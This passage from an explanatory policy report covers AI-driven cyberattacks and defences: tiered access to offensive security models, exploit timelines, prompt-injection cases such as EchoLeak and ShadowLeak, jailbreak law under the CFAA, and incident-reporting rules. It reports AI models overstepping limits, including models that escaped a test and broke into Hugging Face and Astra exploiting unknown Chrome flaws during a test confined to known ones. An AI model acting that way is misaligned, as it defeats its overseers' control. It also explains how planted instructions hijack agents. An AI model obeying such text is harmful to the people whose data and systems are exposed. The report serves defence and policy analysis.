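| Red Team | Organizations only | Authorized penetration tests; ransomware and physical damage stay off limits | 0 of 50 |
| Specialized | Organizations with permission to test systems such as power grids or interbank transfers | Most of what remains | No figure |

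In the Red Team tier, the model completed 34 of the 50 attacks, the same number as with no safeguards. For these users, vetting and monitoring almost entirely replace the model's refusals on this kind of work. A criminal who stole such an account would gain far more than from an ordinary stolen key. Anthropic therefore requires members to let it retain their data to look for misuse, and it reviews applicants for the Specialized tier with the U.S. government.

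Glasswing had gone mainly to large organizations. Under the new rules, smaller ones such as a regional hospital or a town's water utility can now apply to the Defense tier and should have an answer within days. The rules still exclude some legitimate defenders. A freelance penetration tester cannot join the Red Team tier, and a student with no record of reported flaws may not get into any tier. An organization that cannot let Anthropic keep its data has to wait for a planned option without data retention.

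People outside the programs can get some of the benefit indirectly. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 scans code for business customers, who receive its findings but cannot give it instructions. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* also describes security vendors building OpenAI's models into products that other organizations already use. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* says the company has set aside $35 million in credits for groups that help open-source maintainers. A small hospital may be better served by a finished product than by a powerful model it has no staff to run, though it then depends on a vendor to pass on the benefit.

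This arrangement gives AI companies new power. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that access to models is now a source of advantage in the security business, alongside talent, data and infrastructure, and that the two companies help decide who gets access. Companies that control access can also control information. In May 2026, Representative Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that no contract should keep an organization from warning others about urgent cyber risks.

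The study of college cyber-defense prompts found that defenders without special access already run into the safeguards. OpenAI expected Astra to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants, and it limited advanced security work to a small group of testers, planning to give more defenders access later. Until then, most defenders could not use the model's full abilities on their own systems. OpenAI had reason to be cautious because, during a test meant to involve only known flaws, Astra found and used two unknown ones in the engine that runs code in Google's Chrome browser.

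### Whether defense or offense gains more

Attackers and defenders can now both turn a flaw into a working exploit very quickly. Calif's *MAD Bugs* (2026) gives the timeline for one flaw in radare2, a free tool for analyzing programs. On April 6, a researcher on his first day at the company found the flaw with Claude Code at 11:24 a.m. and had a working exploit 24 minutes later. He reported the flaw at 2:48 p.m., and the project had accepted a fix by 5 p.m.

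The radare2 team is known for fast repairs, so this is close to the best case. OpenAI fixed its sign-on flaw in about 14 hours, and Discourse, which makes the forum software, had a fix within two days. Anthropic says serious flaws found by Mythos Preview take two weeks on average to patch. That average presumably covers only patched flaws, so it leaves out the slowest cases.

A patch also protects nobody until users install it. In April, Hacktron showed the risk of delay with the chat program Discord, which contained a copy of the Chrome browser nine major versions out of date. One researcher had Claude Opus build a full exploit chain for it in a week, using a flaw that was already public. The model's work cost $2,283, and the researcher spent about 20 hours helping it when it got stuck.

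Defenders may not notice such attempts either. According to Trent, Hacktron's image campaign sent thousands of malformed files to companies' systems and crashed some of the software that processed them, but only Shopify noticed.

So far, attackers seem to make little use of the flaws AI finds. VulnCheck has linked 442 entries in the public catalog of software flaws to Anthropic and knows of attacks using two of them. In the first half of 2026, it found attacks using 14 of 1,061 AI-discovered flaws, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general. Attackers pick flaws by how easily they can reach them and what they stand to gain. The criminal campaigns of 2025 and 2026 mostly succeeded through stolen passwords and unpatched devices.

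These rates are only partly reassuring. They are based on disclosed flaws, mostly reported by defenders, and detected attacks. A flaw that a criminal group finds with a model and keeps secret appears in neither count. The disclosed flaws are also recent, and attacks may follow as exploits become easier to build.

Whether chatbots help attackers or defenders more seems to depend mainly on who can fix the code. Defenders gain more when the organization that finds a flaw also owns the program and can send out the update itself, as Mozilla did with Firefox. When a fix has to pass through several parties, as with the forum's image library, attackers gain more because they can use a model to exploit the old version before the update arrives. Much of the software that hospitals and utilities run gets its fixes through several parties.

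Anthropic expects defenders to have the advantage in the long run, because developers will be able to catch flaws before they release a program. It considers the present more dangerous because models find flaws quickly and people patch them slowly. It therefore advises organizations to strengthen measures that don't depend on any one patch arriving in time, such as safer default settings, a second login step and complete logs.

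## U.S. guidance, incident records and law

Like Anthropic, federal agencies advise organizations to prepare for attacks that get past the first defense. Nearly all of the agencies' advice on AI is voluntary. The binding law is mainly a 1986 computer crime statute and a set of reporting rules, none of which mentions prompt injection.

### What the agencies recommend

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) contains the fullest federal advice on agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's cyber center (ASD's ACSC) wrote it with CISA, the NSA and their counterparts in Canada, New Zealand and Britain. The guidance tells organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access.

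Read literally, this rules out many products that companies now sell, because a mail assistant reads private messages and a coding agent often runs where passwords and publishing tokens are stored. The guidance recommends that each organization classify an agent's actions by their likely impact and whether they can be undone. It sets no exact limit for low risk, so two companies could follow it and reach opposite decisions about the same assistant.

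One of its examples shows how access accumulates. A company lets an agent handle purchasing, gives it access to financial systems, email and contracts, and checks these permissions only once. An attacker then breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses. The attacker can use the agent to approve payments and rewrite contracts, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action.

The recommended controls include minimal permissions, login credentials that expire when a job ends, and logs that the agent cannot alter. The system's designers, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. Examples are resetting a system, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. Limiting approval to such actions should reduce approval fatigue.

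ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend filters and a clear ranking of instructions to counter prompt injection, but say that input controls only "partially mitigate" common risks. This is consistent with the test results. The document is less useful for setting priorities because it lists well over a hundred practices, more than a small organization could adopt, without ranking them or giving evidence of how much each one helps.

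CISA (2026) urged organizations to read and implement the guidance, but they face no penalty for ignoring it. Federal agencies, however, must protect their own systems with security controls from SP 800-53, a NIST catalog that requires least privilege on all but the lowest-impact systems. Private companies have to follow the catalog only if a contract or another rule requires it.

NIST also publishes a taxonomy of attacks on AI, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, which it last revised in 2025. It separates direct attacks by users, including jailbreaks, from indirect prompt injection. It also sorts attacks by whether the attacker wants to make a system unavailable, corrupt its behavior, extract private information, or misuse it for a forbidden purpose. Under this taxonomy, EchoLeak was an indirect attack on privacy, and a planted instruction to hide an email about a deadline is an indirect attack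 on the system's integrity. The taxonomy gives agencies and vendors a common vocabulary but imposes no duties on them.

### CAISSI's work on agents

CAISI, now called CAISSI, began a project on agent security in January 2026. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) asked developers, customers and researchers about threats, defenses and ways to test them. It covered agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves, but excluded ordinary chatbots and the misuse of agents for cyberattacks, so it did not cover the criminal campaigns run through Claude Code.

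More than 80 substantive comments arrived in March. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems* reports broad agreement that indirect prompt injection is the leading threat. Several companies, including Perplexity and CrowdStrike, argued that agents need at least one fixed check outside the model, because defenses inside it are not enough. Most commenters wanted NIST to extend its existing frameworks to agents rather than write a new one.

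The comments came largely from companies that build or sell these systems, and trade associations asked for the guidance to stay voluntary. One association, ACT, also warned NIST not to assume that every developer has the resources of a giant cloud company. The same concern applies to the long list of practices in the May guidance.

In May, CAISI staff summarized the responses in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). They found that commenters widely agreed that security worries are holding back the adoption of agents. Commenters asked the government for practical instructions, standards and help with sharing information. NIST has said it will use the responses to develop voluntary guidelines.

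The center has few resources for this work. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. It has no permanent director, so the head of NIST is filling in. The story also reports that the center has stopped publishing its research and that in August Congress began asking why.

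The center still contributes to guidance, and its web page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June. But outsiders have lost a noncommercial source of test results like the hijacking measurements CAISI published in 2025.

The White House is also taking a larger role. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that three senior CAISSI officials will work at the White House under the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. Critics told the Associated Press that political pressure could alter or mute the center's findings. Others expect the move to bring the center more attention and money.

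### How often the attacks happen

No agency counts jailbreaks or prompt injections. The best-known ranking of risks for language model applications is the OWASP (2026) top ten, published in August. Prompt injection came first for the third year in a row, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that relatively few recorded incidents involve it.

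Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgment. For this one, OWASP also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. ReversingLabs, a security company, reports that 6,639 of the records, or 86%, had enough detail for automated classifiers to sort them by type. According to Cyber Security News, the practitioners' vote counted for roughly 75% of the final ranking and the incident data for 25%.

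With these weights, the ranking mostly measures expert concern, and a risk can come first even if the data hardly support it. For example, a hypothetical risk that scored ten out of ten in the vote but only two in the data would have a combined score of 8.0. It would rank above one that scored seven in the vote and ten in the data, which would have 7.75.

The incident total may also include flaws that nobody has exploited, because an entry in a vulnerability database only describes a flaw. EchoLeak has an entry, for example, although no attacker is known to have used it. The total also does not account for how many agents were in use, so it cannot be used to estimate the chance that any one of them will be attacked.

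OWASP's categories also overlap. SC Media lists disclosure of sensitive information second and excessive agency (a system's ability to do more than it should) third. A theft like ShadowLeak involves all three top risks. If a record describes only the leaked data, a classifier may well file it under disclosure rather than prompt injection. Invicti (2026), a security vendor, says OWASP widened its definition of prompt injection this year to include attacks that persist in memory, so comparisons with earlier lists are also rough.

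Another way to look for attacks is to scan public pages for planted instructions. In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei* searched research papers posted online before peer review and found hidden prompts in 17 of them, from 14 institutions in eight countries. The prompts told AI tools to give the paper a favorable review, and many were in white or tiny text.

That search shows that people outside security research plant injections for their own benefit, but not whether any reviewer used an AI tool or whether the tool followed the injected instructions. Such scans also find only text that is public and recognizable as an instruction. They miss anything sent by email, and they might have missed EchoLeak's message even on a public page, because it seemed to address a human reader.

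### Why the records are thin

The public catalog of software flaws works best for programs that customers install, because they can use an entry's identifier, called a CVE number, to look up which version to replace. When a company repairs a chatbot on its own servers, customers have nothing to install, so the company has less reason to request a number. A model's general tendency to obey planted text is even harder to catalog, because no faulty line of code causes it and no version fully fixes it.

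Attacks like ShadowLeak may go unreported because they can leave no sign that a victim would notice. An employee whose assistant omits a message from a summary may never learn that the message existed.

AI companies can search their own logs, but each sees only its part of an attack. The attacker in Mexico, for example, used models from two companies. A criminal who runs an open model on a rented machine leaves no conversation logs with any AI company. The companies also decide which cases to publish, and they tend to report campaigns that they detected and stopped.

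Even a well-known attack can be misclassified, as when reports called the Amazon Q compromise a prompt injection. The opposite error could happen with Cline, where a prompt injection could be recorded as an ordinary supply chain attack because that is what the people who downloaded the unauthorized version experienced.

Lockheed Martin and another commenter on the January request proposed a shared database of AI vulnerabilities modeled on the CVE catalog. It could record flaws in hosted services and label them consistently, but even a complete database would give only a minimum count of attacks, because undetected ones would be missing.

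### What computer crime law covers

The main federal statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). One provision covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, or exceeds their authorized access, and obtains information. Another covers anyone who knowingly transmits "a program, information, code, or command" and so intentionally causes damage without authorization. Damage includes impairing data or making it unavailable.

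Someone who steals email through a planted injection never logs in to the mailbox. A prosecutor would probably argue that the attacker gained access through the assistant, as other criminals do through malicious programs. The defense could answer that the assistant had permission to read the mail and that the attacker only sent it text. The prosecutor seems to have the better argument, because the user gave permission to the assistant, not to the attacker.

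An injection that makes an agent delete files fits the second provision better, since planted text is at least "information". The injection that gets an apartment listing recommended fits neither provision very well, because it takes no data and damages nothing. A court might find that fraud or consumer protection law suits it better.

Jailbreaks are harder to classify legally because the user has an account and is allowed to send the model messages. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court considered the case of a police sergeant who had searched a license plate database in return for money. The Court compared access to a gate that is either up or down, and held that he had not exceeded his authorized access because he was entitled to use the database, even though his purpose was forbidden.

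Under that reading, a company would have to show that its model's refusal is a closed gate and that a jailbreak opens it. The user would reply that they already had access to the model and that the company objected only to how they used it. The Court expressly left open whether a gate must be technical or can be a limit in a contract, so it is unclear whether a chatbot's terms of use count.

A company has a stronger case when a user extracts information that the company stored and tried to keep private. In February 2025 OpenEvidence, which makes a chatbot for doctors, sued its competitor Pathway Medical in federal court in Massachusetts. It alleged that Pathway had used false credentials and crafted prompts to obtain OpenEvidence's system prompt, and its claims included violations of the CFAA. A court could rule on the alleged use of false credentials without deciding whether the prompts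 were unlawful, so the case is a poor test of prompts alone.

Microsoft's suit against Storm-2139 has the same limitation. It also includes CFAA claims, but the defendants allegedly used stolen keys, which is unauthorized access regardless of what they then typed. People who return to a service after a ban risk similar claims. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company had violated the CFAA by continuing to access Facebook after receiving a letter telling it to stop.

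Courts have not settled how the statute applies to a planted injection or to a jailbreak from a valid account. This uncertainty matters more to people who jailbreak a model to study it than to the hackers in the 2025 and 2026 campaigns, who broke into other people's networks and could face charges for that alone.

### Protection for researchers

Under a Justice Department policy adopted in May 2022, federal prosecutors are not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. Such research means accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. The researcher must also use the results mainly to make that type of device or service, or its users, safer. Looking for flaws to extort a system's owner does not qualify.

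A researcher who plants an injection in their own test mailbox and reports the result privately fits this description well. One who tests on a stranger's mailbox would not, because the test exposes a real person's messages. Jailbreak research fits less clearly. Getting a chatbot to help exploit a server probably reveals a security flaw, but a prosecutor might not consider biased or offensive output a security flaw.

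Under the same policy, breaking a website's terms of use is not enough by itself for a charge of exceeding authorized access. An ordinary user who jailbreaks a chatbot out of curiosity therefore runs little risk of federal prosecution under the CFAA. But the policy consists of instructions to federal prosecutors, which the department can change. It does not bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing.

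Permission from the company gives researchers better protection, but only for the work it covers. Hacktron's researchers had permission for only part of their break-in at OpenAI, but OpenAI paid them anyway. Another company could have treated the rest as unauthorized access, and the researchers would have had to rely on their good faith.

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act raises a separate problem because it restricts bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Researchers asked for an exemption to study bias and other harmful output in generative AI. The Library of Congress refused in October 2024, after the Copyright Office concluded that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own platforms. An exemption would not have stopped a company from closing a researcher's account.

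### Which incidents organizations must report

Two kinds of reporting law may apply. New state laws cover the developers of the most powerful models, while older rules cover organizations that suffer any kind of cyberattack.

| Rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
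| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Large developers of such models | A critical safety incident, in terms close to California's | 72 hours |
| Securities and Exchange Commission rules from 2023 | Public companies | A cyber incident important enough to matter to investors | Four business days after the company decides that it is |
| Defense contract rules | Contractors that hold protected defense information | A cyber incident affecting that information or the systems that hold it | 72 hours |
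| Federal law on critical infrastructure (CIRCIA) | Organizations that CISA's final rule covers | A substantial cyber incident, or a ransom payment | 72 hours, or 24 hours for a ransom |

SB 53 defines critical safety incidents narrowly. Theft of a model, or loss of control over it, counts if it kills or injures someone. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, and the law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The last type is a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

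None of the jailbreaks and injections described earlier clearly meets that standard. The breach of Mexican government bodies was very large, but a person directed it and no deaths are known. Amazon's bypass of Fable 5's safeguards did no known harm, though it led the government to impose an export control order. ShadowLeak and EchoLeak were demonstrations. The closest case may be the OpenAI models that escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, but nobody had jailbroken or hijacked them.

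The older rules cover more of these attacks because they depend on the damage done. A public company that lost important data through its mail assistant would have to tell investors, and every state has a law requiring notice to people whose personal data, such as Social Security numbers, is stolen. The notifying organization may describe what was taken without explaining that a planted instruction caused the theft, so a properly reported attack may not be counted as a prompt injection.

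CIRCIA could eventually produce better records, since it requires reports to describe the incident and the attacker's methods. Congress passed it in 2022, but the reporting duty begins only when CISA's final rule takes effect. The agency missed its October 2025 deadline and moved its target to May 2026. The rule would mostly not cover small businesses or individual chatbot users.

The federal definition of a security incident does not clearly cover a hijacked agent. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act, which governs federal agencies' own systems, defines an incident partly as something that endangers data or systems "without lawful authority", but an agent under prompt injection may do all its damage with permissions its owner gave it. Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that this definition, and the one in its incident response guide, SP 800-61, do not fit an authorized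 agent that causes harm. The Act also counts security policy violations as incidents, so an agency could often still report the case, but only if it has a policy on what the agent must not do.

New federal guidance leaves a similar gap. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, including notifying the government, for organizations that train or test powerful agents. Its term "SI control incident" covers significant actions that nobody instructed the agent to take, which excludes those directed by the operator or by "any adversarial source". The term therefore apparently doesn't cover a break-in that an agent commits because of a planted email, although it can cover one that the agent commits on its own.

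The exclusion is reasonable in a document about agents that escape control, since a hijacked agent calls for a different investigation. But in the first hours of an incident, a company may not know whether its agent escaped control or was hijacked, and someone must search everything the agent read for an attacker's text.

NIST is working on broader advice. In May 2026 it held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. A presentation there, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguished formal reports to a government body from the ongoing exchange of safety information among companies, researchers and governments. Such exchanges could cover the failed attempts and harmless demonstrations that no law requires anyone to report.

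NIST's November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), says future work includes updating SP 800-61 and clarifying what developers, deployers and users should each do after an incident. If an attacker stole data through a mail assistant, for example, that would mean deciding who checks the logs when the customer owns the mailbox but only the AI company has a record of what the model read.
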